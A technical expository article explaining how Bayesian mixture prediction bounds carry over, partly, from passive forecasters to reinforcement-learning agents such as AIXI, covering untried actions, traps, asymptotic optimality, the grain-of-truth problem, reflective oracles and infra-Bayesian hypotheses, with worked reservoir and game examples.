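# Extending Bayesian mixture bounds from passive prediction to agents that shape their own data

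## What a mixture bound promises a passive predictor

A Bayesian mixture predicts by averaging the forecasts of many candidate rules. As outcomes come in, the rules that forecast well gain weight in the average. If one of the candidate rules is correct, the mixture's total expected error over all time is guaranteed to stay below a fixed number, a result that dates back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s and 1970s. This guarantee applies to a predictor that only observes. Theorists of learning agents, including some who work on AI safety, have tried to extend it to systems whose outputs change what they observe next, where it holds only in part.

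A weather forecaster is a simple example of a passive predictor. Each evening she announces a probability of rain for the next day, and her announcement has no effect on the weather. She does not know the rule behind the weather in her town, but she has a list of candidates. One gives rain an 80 percent chance after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one, another gives 30 percent every day, and others give a probability that depends on the date. Each candidate is a hypothesis, a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation given the observations so far. Before the first day she assigns every hypothesis a prior weight, a positive number for how credible she finds it, and the weights add up to one.

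Her forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each day she applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescaling so that the new weights, called posterior weights, add up to one. Suppose she has two hypotheses with equal weight, and one gives an 80 percent chance of rain tomorrow while the other gives 20 percent. She forecasts 50 percent. It rains, and the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. If both hypotheses repeat their forecasts for the following day, she forecasts 68 percent.

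### Deriving the bound

Let x stand for the first n outcomes, μ for the true source, w for the prior weight of μ, and ν for any hypothesis in the class, with prior weight w(ν). The mixture, ξ, gives the whole sequence the probability

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν.

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the single term that belongs to the truth:

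ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x).

Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, calls this inequality the mixture's most interesting property. Besides the inequality, the bound needs little more than a measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence between the truth and a forecast is the expected value, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the forecast probability. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the true chance of rain is 80 percent and the forecast is 50 percent, the divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats.

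The probability of a sequence is the product of the day-by-day probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) is a sum of day-by-day logarithms. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Writing dₜ for the divergence on day t and E for the expectation under the true source,

E[d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ] = E[ln(μ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ ln(1/w).

The number of days does not appear on the right, so the limit covers the whole future. This is the passive bound.

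For a prior weight of w = 2⁻²⁰, roughly the share of one hypothesis among a million equally weighted ones, the bound is 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9 nats over all time. In expectation, the forecaster therefore announces 50 percent when the true probability is 80 percent on at most about 72 days. Hutter also shows that the expected number of days on which the mixture's probability is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². For an error of ten percentage points, that is 1,386 days. Doubling the size of the class adds only 0.7 nats to the bound, so the bound stays fairly small even for very large classes.

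The same algebra shows how a hypothesis that predicts badly loses weight. Each day, Bayes' rule multiplies its weight relative to the truth's by the probability it gave the outcome, divided by the probability the truth gave. A hypothesis that keeps giving 50 percent when the true probability is 80 percent loses on average 0.19 nats a day against the truth. If it began with a thousand times the truth's weight, it will have lost that lead after about 36 such days. The log of the truth's posterior weight rises in expectation by exactly the mixture's KL error, and since no weight can exceed one, the total rise cannot exceed ln(1/w). Paul Christiano (2016), in *Handling adversarial errors*, describes the mechanism in the same terms and adds a case where it has no effect. A hypothesis can describe a very different world and yet make the same predictions as the truth on almost every occasion. His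 example is the hypothesis that the observed world is a simulation that will some day stop. Such a hypothesis keeps its weight relative to the truth until the day their forecasts differ.

### What the proof assumes

The step from the sum to its single true term requires realizability, the assumption that the true source belongs to the class and has positive prior weight. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) proved a bound on total squared error that doesn't need this assumption. The bound is the smallest value, over all hypotheses ν in the class, of ln(1/w(ν)) plus the total KL divergence of ν from the truth. A small error in the best hypothesis therefore adds little to the bound at first. If that hypothesis has weight 2⁻²⁰ and diverges from the truth by 0.001 nats a day, the bound is about 24 nats after 10,000 days. But it keeps growing, so it no longer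 guarantees that the total error is finite.

Solomonoff secured realizability by admitting every computable hypothesis and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. If a program of k bits generates an infinite binary sequence, the total error of this universal mixture on that sequence is at most about k · ln 2 (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*). The total error can be unbounded when only some of the bits are predictable. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the remaining bits may follow no program at all. Earlier work had shown that the mixture's error on the repeated bits tends to zero, but they prove that the sum of those errors can be infinite. The universal mixture is also not computable, because no computable predictor succeeds on all computable sequences.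 Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives Hilary Putnam's short argument: for any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence by choosing at every step an outcome to which the predictor gives probability at most one half, so the predictor never learns to predict that sequence.

The proof also assumes that the source does not react to the predictions, as Hutter and Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, state explicitly. Rain meets this condition, but road traffic may not, because a published forecast of a jam sends drivers onto other roads. One part of the result holds for any sequence, whatever produced it. If each forecast is scored by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, Sterkenburg shows that the mixture's total score exceeds that of any hypothesis ν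 in the class by at most ln(1/w(ν)). *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) notes that readers may find it "somewhat confusing" that this constant does not depend on what generates the data. But the inequality only compares scores on the sequence that occurred. Where forecasts influence outcomes, other forecasts would have produced another sequence, and the inequality does not limit how much better that sequence might have been.

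Practical systems only approximate the mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied a predictor that lies within a KL divergence of η from the exact mixture, as a trained neural network might. They proved that, for a source with prior weight w, the worst-case extra error is of order η/w. At a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, a divergence of one thousandth of a bit permits extra error on the order of a thousand bits, while the exact mixture's total error is at most 20 bits. Their construction uses an opening sequence that the true source always produces but to which the mixture assigns very low probability, and replaces the predictions that follow it with coin flips. Because the mixture rarely produces this sequence, the change adds little to the average divergence. When Li and Teng average over sources according to the prior, the extra error falls to order η. Claiming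 the passive bound for a learned predictor therefore requires a much closer approximation for rare sources than average performance would suggest.

### What the bound leaves open

The 13.9 nats of loss can fall on any days. A mixture that gives probability 2⁻²⁰ to an outcome that is in fact certain uses up the entire allowance in one step, and the proof allows this to happen even after years of good forecasts. This is the basis of Christiano's concern about learning systems, since a proof that the learner makes few mistakes in total does not rule out mistakes at the moments that matter most. He also points out that the limit on total mistakes requires the learner to keep receiving feedback. A system that trains for a month and then runs in a fixed version can repeat the same error indefinitely.

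The bound also doesn't determine how much loss an error causes. Hutter derives a loss bound for a decision-maker who chooses the best action according to the mixture, assuming that each loss lies between 0 and 1 and that actions do not affect the source. If someone who knows the truth would lose L in total, this decision-maker's expected loss is at most 2D + 2√(L·D) higher, where D is the total expected KL divergence. With D at 13.9 nats, the excess is at most 28 when L is zero and about 263 when L is 1,000. These figures scale with the largest possible single loss. If one day's mistake can be a million times as harmful as an ordinary one, the limit in ordinary units is a million times larger, and a single failed flood warning can account for all the excess loss.

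The bound also holds only on average over everything the source might produce, so an unlucky run can exceed it. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the total KL error stays below e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)). For a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ and 99 percent confidence, this is about 333 nats, some 24 times the expected limit. For general bounded losses, Frey and colleagues show that the average excess loss per prediction over T predictions shrinks in proportion to 1/√(T·δ), compared with 1/√T in the earlier result in expectation. At a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the rate is therefore a thousand times larger than in expectation. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no bound of this form can depend on a smaller power of 1/δ. However, their impossibility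 proof allows the learner to use any approximating distribution. For a mixture that contains the truth, inserting the 2013 bound into an intermediate lemma of Frey and colleagues improves the dependence on 1/δ to a logarithmic one.

### From predictor to agent

Suppose the forecaster also controls the gates of a reservoir. Each day she decides how far to open them, and her decision affects the next day's water level. The standard model of such a situation is a loop in which, at each step t, the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. The reward is a number, which Leike and Hutter (2015) take to lie between 0 and 1 in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. At the reservoir, the observation is the water level, and the reward might be 1 for a day without flood or shortage. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

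A policy maps each history to an action or, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), to a probability distribution over actions. Given the history and the latest action, the environment determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Veness and colleagues impose one restriction on the environment, that later actions cannot change the probabilities of earlier observations.

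Rewards may go on forever, so the model needs a discount function, a list of non-negative weights γ₁, γ₂, … with a finite sum. The value of a policy at time t, given the history, is the expected discounted sum of the rewards from t onwards, divided by the sum of the remaining weights so that it stays between 0 and 1. The effective horizon is the number of steps needed to cover all but a small fraction of the remaining weight. If each weight is 0.99 times the one before, the next 459 steps cover 99 percent of it. The regret of policy π in environment μ up to step m, written Rₘ(π, μ) in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is the expected total reward of the best policy over m steps minus that of π. Regret can also be measured against a mentor's policy instead of the best one.

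The hypotheses are now candidate environments, and the mixture averages the probabilities they give to observations and rewards for a given series of actions. Once the policy is fixed, each candidate environment defines a distribution over histories. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) states that the mixture's distribution over histories under any policy is the weighted sum of the candidates' distributions under that policy. The single-term inequality therefore still holds, and Veness and colleagues give the full proof, conditioning on the actions. The resulting bound limits errors in predicting the results of actions the agent takes, but not of actions it doesn't take.

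AIXI is the agent that maximises expected discounted reward under a universal mixture. Hutter introduced it in 2000 as an ideal of rational action in an unknown environment. The mixture contains every computable environment, each with prior weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. At every step AIXI considers all possible continuations of the history up to its horizon, weighs them by the posterior mixture, and takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way. For a true environment with K = 1,000, Veness and colleagues' theorem limits AIXI's total expected squared prediction error to 1,000 · ln 2, or about 693. AIXI is not computable, so it is also outside its own class of environments. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other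 agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In a particular environment, AIXI may still collect less reward than the best policy for that environment.

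## Which parts of the bound survive when outputs change inputs

The passive bound still holds for the reservoir operator's forecasts for the gate settings she uses, and the proof takes a few lines. But even perfect forecasts do not guarantee her a good reward.

### Predictions along the agent's own path

Under a policy π and an environment ν, the probability of a history h is the product of two parts: A(h), the product of the probabilities that π gives to the actions in h, and ν(h), the product of the probabilities that ν gives to the observations and rewards that follow them. The truth therefore gives the history probability A(h) · μ(h) and the mixture gives it A(h) · ξ(h). The policy's part cancels in the ratio:

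(A(h) · μ(h)) / (A(h) · ξ(h)) = μ(h)/ξ(h) ≤ 1/w.

The logarithm of this ratio is again a sum over steps, so

E[d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ] ≤ ln(1/w).

Here E is the expectation over the histories that π and μ produce together. The term dₜ is the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the observation and reward at step t, given the history and the action just taken. The proof places no condition on how π chooses actions, so it covers a fixed schedule, coin flips, and a planner such as AIXI that bases its actions on the mixture itself.

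A similar result holds for long-run forecasts. Hutter proved in 2005 that AIXI learns the value of its own actions, but he showed convergence only in mean. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for any policy π, the difference between the value the mixture assigns to π and the true value of π goes to zero with probability one. The proof uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Values are averages of rewards between 0 and 1, so the two values differ by at most the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions over future histories. The single-term inequality then implies that this distance goes to zero along the agent's path. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

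The posterior weight of the true hypothesis also stays above some positive number with probability one, whatever the agent does, as Hutter proves in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. The ratio of its prior weight to its posterior weight never rises in expectation, so the chance that its weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most one percent.

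### Actions the agent avoids

Suppose the operator has only two settings, A and B, and each day's reward is 1 or 0. She considers two hypotheses about the chance that the reward is 1, and the second is true.

| Hypothesis | Chance of reward under A | Chance of reward under B | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 10% | 5% | 0.99 |
| H2 (true) | 10% | 90% | 0.01 |

The mixture gives B a 5.85 percent chance of a reward, which is lower than A's, so an operator who always takes the setting with the higher expected reward for that day takes A. Both hypotheses give the same probability to each outcome of A, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 0.99 and 0.01. Her forecasts are exact, though the bound allows a total error of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Yet over 1,000 days she collects about 100 rewards, while B would have brought her about 900.

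The mixture's forecast for B is wrong by 2.2 nats every day, but this error is never added to the total because she never takes B. If she took B once and was rewarded, the weight of H2 would rise from 1 percent to about 15 percent.

An operator who plans ahead would try B. If each day's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the previous day's, a five-day trial loses her about 0.25 rewards in expectation, because H1 is probably true and B is then slightly worse. The one percent chance that H2 is true adds about 0.8 rewards in expectation, since she could then use B from that point on. Planning solves the problem here because the expected loss from the trial is small and the prior gives H2 enough probability. It would not help under a dogmatic prior, which gives much weight to a hypothesis under which leaving a fixed policy is disastrous.

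### Few errors, large losses

Hutter's loss bound for passive prediction turned a limit on forecast errors into a limit on losses. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains a small example in which this step fails for an agent. The agent's first action, 0 or 1, determines every later reward in each of two environments. In one environment, the agent receives 1 at every step if it began with 0, and nothing if it began with 1. In the other, the rewards are reversed, so either first action leaves the agent with no reward in one of the two environments.

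With equal prior weights, the bound on the total prediction error is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The first reward identifies the true environment, so the agent incurs all 0.69 nats of error at once and predicts perfectly afterwards. It may still lose all 1,000 rewards over 1,000 steps. If its actions did not affect the source, the loss bound would limit its excess loss to about 1.4.

The passive loss bound compares two decision-makers who face the same sequence of outcomes. The better-informed one gains an advantage only at steps where the other's forecast is wrong, so the advantage stops growing when the errors stop. But an agent and the best policy can go through different histories. After one bad action, the agent may receive a reward of 0 at every step, and predict it correctly, while the best policy receives 1. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which discusses this problem under the name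 HeavenHell, concludes that no useful bound on an agent's value depends on the complexity of the environment alone. In sequence prediction, complexity is the only property of the source that affects the loss bounds.

### Four checks

Someone who wants to apply the passive bound to an agent can check for four separate failures.

- Untried actions stay untested. Take the hypotheses that still have appreciable posterior weight and compare their forecasts for the actions the agent avoids. If the differences are large enough to change which action is best, and the policy will not try those actions again, further data will not settle the matter. At the reservoir, the forecasts for B differ by 85 percentage points on the first day and on the thousandth.
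- Hypotheses influence which data arrive. Remove one hypothesis from the mixture, rescale the other weights, and see whether the agent's next action changes. If it does, that hypothesis affects the evidence for and against itself. Without H1 the operator would switch to B, the only setting that can reduce the weight of H1. If she took A because of a fixed schedule, B would still be untested, but neither hypothesis would have any influence on the data.
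- One error can be permanent. Compare the highest value the agent can attain before an action with the highest it can attain afterwards. If an action lowers this value for good, it leads into a trap, and a limit on the number of errors does not limit the loss. The comparison has to cover every environment in the class, because the agent does not know which one is true.
- The quantity predicted depends on the prediction. Change the announced forecast, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the probability of the outcome changes. Suppose that drivers react to traffic forecasts in such a way that a jam occurs exactly when the forecast gives it less than a 50 percent chance. Every forecast then gives the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so the error is at least 0.69 nats a day and its total has no limit. The passive bound does not apply to such performative prediction, because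 no hypothesis that ignores the forecast is true.

### Optimality in the limit

Since no general bound on lost reward exists, theorists have asked whether an agent can at least become optimal eventually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give two definitions. Let V*(t) be the highest value attainable from the agent's history at step t in the true environment, and V(t) the value of the agent's own policy from the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment of the class,

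V*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞.

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first n steps tends to zero as n grows. Such an agent may make serious errors infinitely often, as long as the fraction of steps with such errors tends to zero. In random environments, the limits must hold with probability one.

Both definitions measure the agent against what it can still achieve from its current position. An agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal. As *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out, the best policy would do just as badly from there. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme case of an agent that destroys itself at the first step and receives zero reward from then on. Asymptotic optimality is therefore a standard for exploration, and an agent can meet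 it without being safe or useful.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, disproved this for every fixed prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents a short proof of the version in Orseau (2013), *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*.

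Suppose that in some environment action β gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Action α, taken at step t, starts a detour without reward that lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left. With a discount factor of 0.99, a detour that starts at step 1,000 lasts 688 steps. If a Bayes-optimal agent took α infinitely often, the true value of its policy at those steps would be at most 1/t, which tends to zero, and by the convergence theorem its estimate of that value would also tend to zero. But this environment is deterministic, so when it is the true one, the environment's posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w, and the estimated value of always taking β is at least w/2. The agent chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, so its estimate cannot tend to zero, and it must stop taking α after some step.

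Now take a second environment that is identical up to that step, but in which α yields a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The agent receives the same data in both environments, keeps taking β, and loses half a unit of value at every later step. It correctly estimates its own prospects throughout. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any other design could do better, and proved three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

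- No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for any computable discount function. In their proof, the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking "down" for long stretches. In another environment, a long enough stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". With a discount factor of 0.99, a stretch of 29 steps is enough. The policy never discovers this, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.
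- No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. A computable environment can run the policy's program, work out its next action, and pay 1 for any other action. The policy then receives nothing, while the best policy receives 1 at every step.
- For some discount functions, no policy at all is weakly asymptotically optimal. If the weight of step k is 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t. A sufficiently long trial then takes as many steps as the agent has already lived through. Repeating such trials for ever keeps the average value below the optimum, while stopping them leaves some rewards undiscovered.

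For geometric discounting, where each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal but incomputable policy. It acts as if the true environment were the first one in a list that fits the history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it also starts a burst of log t random actions. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, but the share of time they take up tends to zero. This guarantee is of little practical use. With a discount factor of 0.99, the proof relies on bursts of 368 steps to detect an average shortfall of 0.1. If the logarithm is natural, bursts reach that length only after about 10¹⁶⁰ steps.

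*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that the first and third negative results hold only for deterministic policies. A randomised policy can let the chance of starting a long trial shrink towards zero while those chances still add up over time. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one environment from the posterior, follows the best policy for it over an effective horizon, and then draws again. At the reservoir, each draw has a one percent chance of picking H2 and sending the operator to B. In general environments, the expected gap between this agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* goes further, describing an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its effective horizon is bounded. No computable agent can achieve strong optimality in that class, so this agent is not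 computable either.

### Guarantees for restricted classes

A Bayes-optimal agent does better when every environment in the class allows recovery and thorough exploration. Suppose some policy comes within Δ of the best total reward in every environment of the class. Hutter shows that the Bayes-optimal policy then comes within Δ/w of the best total reward in the true environment, where w is that environment's prior weight. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises the weighted average of total reward, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger than the other policy's, which is at most Δ. No shortfall is negative, so the true environment's contribution to this average, w times its shortfall, is also at most Δ.

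The bound for agents contains the prior weight w as 1/w, whereas the prediction bound contains only ln(1/w). At w = 2⁻²⁰, 1/w is about a million and ln(1/w) is about 13.9.

Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the current one and the action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, so no state permanently cuts the agent off from the others. For a finite class of these environments, the average shortfall per step over m steps is at most proportional to m^(−1/3). If the constant for the comparison policy is 1 and w is 2⁻²⁰, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 10²¹ steps.

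For discounted rewards, the Bayes-optimal agent's value converges to the optimum in this class if the effective horizon grows without limit, because the share of remaining value lost to a full round of exploration then shrinks to zero. With a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent from ever exploring enough, even though every mistake is reversible.

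## Checking that the hypotheses can include a world that contains the learner

The passive bound requires the true environment to be one of the hypotheses. A rain forecaster can hope to meet this condition with a long enough list of hypotheses, because the weather does not depend on her, but an agent may be unable to meet it with any list. Suppose a program runs a reservoir and a copy of the program runs another reservoir upstream. Tomorrow's water level in the lower reservoir depends on the copy's decision, which depends on the copy's prediction of what the first program will do. A true hypothesis about the water level must therefore reproduce the first program's reasoning.

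This is difficult partly because of the program's running time. If the program averages a million hypotheses and each takes up to a second to produce a forecast, the average can take a million seconds, or more than 11 days. A hypothesis that simulates the whole program takes just as long, so it is not among the one-second hypotheses unless some shortcut leads to the same decisions. The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* adds a logical obstacle, which is that an agent with a perfect model of itself could adopt the policy of doing the opposite of what the model predicts.

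### An environment that contradicts the forecast

An environment can do the same to a mixture, using the method of Putnam's argument against computable predictors. At every step it computes the mixture's forecast and produces whichever observation, 0 or 1, has the lower forecast probability, or 0 if the two are equal. The mixture therefore assigns the first n observations a joint probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ.

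If this environment belonged to the class with prior weight w, the single-term inequality would require the mixture to give the same observations a probability of at least w. For w = 2⁻²⁰, the two conditions contradict each other after 21 steps. The environment therefore cannot belong to the class, whatever the class contains. Adding it does not help, because the mixture then changes and the same argument excludes a different environment.

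Other agents can cause the same problem without trying to contradict anyone. AIXI is not in its own hypothesis class, and neither is any environment that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is then no guarantee that two AIXI agents learn to predict each other.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists had already met this difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player acts Bayes-optimally and gives positive prior weight to the strategies the others actually use. This last condition, called a grain of truth, is realizability applied to the other players. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. The grain-of-truth problem is to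 find a large class of policies that also contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that class.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small class of policies that contains a best response to any prior over its members. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. A player always scores more in a round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains the policies that cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it.

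Meulemans and colleagues describe how adding the missing policy starts a loop. If player 2 adds player 1's policy to her hypotheses, her own best policy may change, and player 1's hypotheses may not include the new one. If he adds it, his best policy may change too. Several impossibility theorems suggested that no large class of policies could avoid this loop. One of them, by John Nachbar, assumes roughly that for every randomised policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions the randomised one takes with at least some fixed probability. Leike and colleagues' solution does not meet this condition.

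### Reflective oracles

Their solution uses a device that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they could not compute themselves. A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. It asks whether T, given x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. T may consult the same oracle while it runs. For a program that always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

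- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the oracle returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return 0 or 1 at random.

The third rule prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always returned 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always returning 0 fails in the same way. If the oracle returned 1 70 percent of the time, the program would output 1 only 30 percent of the time, and the second rule would then require the oracle to always return 0. The oracle can only be consistent by returning 1 exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability one half, which is a tie, so the third rule permits the random answer.

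Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle follows these rules for all programs at once. Leike and colleagues then solved the grain-of-truth problem in four steps.

1. They take all programs that can consult the oracle as the class of environments. Some programs may run for ever without an output, and the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1. The class contains every computable environment.
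2. They show that the Bayesian mixture over this class is itself a member of the class.
3. They show that a program with the oracle can follow an optimal policy for any environment in the class. To choose between actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β), it refers the oracle to a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, and asks whether this exceeds one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle returns 1 and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may choose at random, but then both actions are optimal.
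4. It follows that an environment which contains other Bayes-optimal agents over the same class also belongs to the class.

The passive bound therefore holds for an agent surrounded by agents as powerful as itself. It also limits how often the contradicting environment can contradict the mixture's forecast, if that environment can get the forecast only from the oracle. Whenever the forecast differs from 50 percent, the environment produces the less likely observation with certainty, and the mixture has an error of at least ln 2. With a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, the expected number of such steps is at most 20. At all other steps the forecast is exactly 50 percent, and the oracle's random answers determine what the environment does.

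The consequences for games depend on whether the players know the rules. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem for known repeated games in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution. In unknown games, Bayes-optimal players can fail to reach equilibrium even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always plays heads. Each could win every round by changing strategy, but under some dogmatic priors both policies are Bayes-optimal. If all players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is within ε of its best response tends to one.

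These are theoretical results. Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that converges to the correct one, but nobody can tell from the series how close the latest answer is. The results also require all the agents to use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for human players. They consider it more plausible for an agent that models itself, or for the parts of a single system. The true environment does not need to use the oracle, as long as it belongs to the class.

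### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents described so far predict the environment but treat their own actions as given. Meulemans and colleagues replace the environment with a universe, a hypothesis that gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent updates its weights after each observation, as before, and now also after each of its own actions, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the world.

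This matters most when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. It gives 45 percent probability to universes in which both cooperate, 45 percent to those in which both defect, and 5 percent to each of the two mixed cases. Each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. If the agent conditions on its own cooperation, the probability that the copy cooperates rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the expected payoff is 2.7. If it conditions on defecting, the expected payoff is 1.4. An agent that does not treat its action as evidence about the copy's action would keep the probability at 50 percent and expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the first way of reasoning, known as evidential decision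 theory, rather than the second, known as causal decision theory.

As in passive prediction, if the true universe has prior weight w, the total prediction loss is at most ln(1/w). Here, this loss also includes errors in predicting the agent's own actions. But the true universe contains the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's prior and planning method. Changing either one can change which universe is true, so a designer cannot work out w from the external environment alone.

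An ordinary universal prior does not meet the condition. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that predicts both actions and observations with a single universal mixture. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this agent's behaviour lies outside its own hypothesis class, and that it fails to learn from certain incomputable sequences. They satisfy the condition in two ways, with a reflective oracle and with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor's oracle answers questions about the mixture's own forecasts, and programs that never produce an output add nothing to the mixture. This construction requires all agents to share one prior. It also limits how many times each agent can consult the oracle per action, which rules out exact planning over an infinite future.

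Even when the agent's universe is in the hypothesis class, accurate self-prediction does not ensure good actions. Meulemans and colleagues consider agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on their self-model for everything after that. They construct a computable environment and a universal prior for which such an agent never converges to the policy that is best according to its own beliefs. Agents whose planning horizon grows without limit do converge to that policy, but their beliefs may still be wrong about actions they never take.

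### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, which does not require a hypothesis that is both true and complete. A hypothesis can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows why ordinary guarantees are not enough when the true environment is missing from the hypothesis class. Suppose action A always has a lower loss than action B, whatever the agent observes. A policy takes B as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to A when the pattern breaks. If the observations are fair coin flips, this policy takes B only twice in expectation, and its regret is low in every environment where each observation depends only on the latest action. But in an environment whose observations always alternate,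 it takes B forever. Enlarging the hypothesis class does not solve the problem, because the same failure can occur with more complicated patterns.

In the simplest version of infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis H is a set of environments. The agent judges a policy by its expected reward in the worst environment of the set. Let V(H) be the highest worst-case reward that any policy can secure over N steps. A regret bound then has the form

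expected reward ≥ V(H) − R(N)

for every hypothesis H in the class and every environment in H. It is useful if R(N) grows more slowly than N. The true environment only has to belong to one of the sets, and a set can include environments that no program could compute.

In the earlier example, every second bit repeats the one before it and the others are free. At each step the agent can guess the next bit, for a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or pass for a reward of 0.6. An ordinary hypothesis must give probabilities for all the bits, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all sequences with this repetition. The best worst-case policy guesses the repeated bits and passes on the others, which guarantees a total reward of 800 over 1,000 steps. The guarantee holds even if another program predicts the agent's guesses and sets the free bits to the opposite.

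If the free bits are always 1, an agent that knew this would collect 1,000. The first hypothesis guarantees only 800, but the class can also include a second hypothesis that every bit is 1. The agent can then guess 1 on the free bits until one is 0, and pass on all later free bits. Its total falls short of the worst-case value of either hypothesis by at most 0.6, however long the sequence is.

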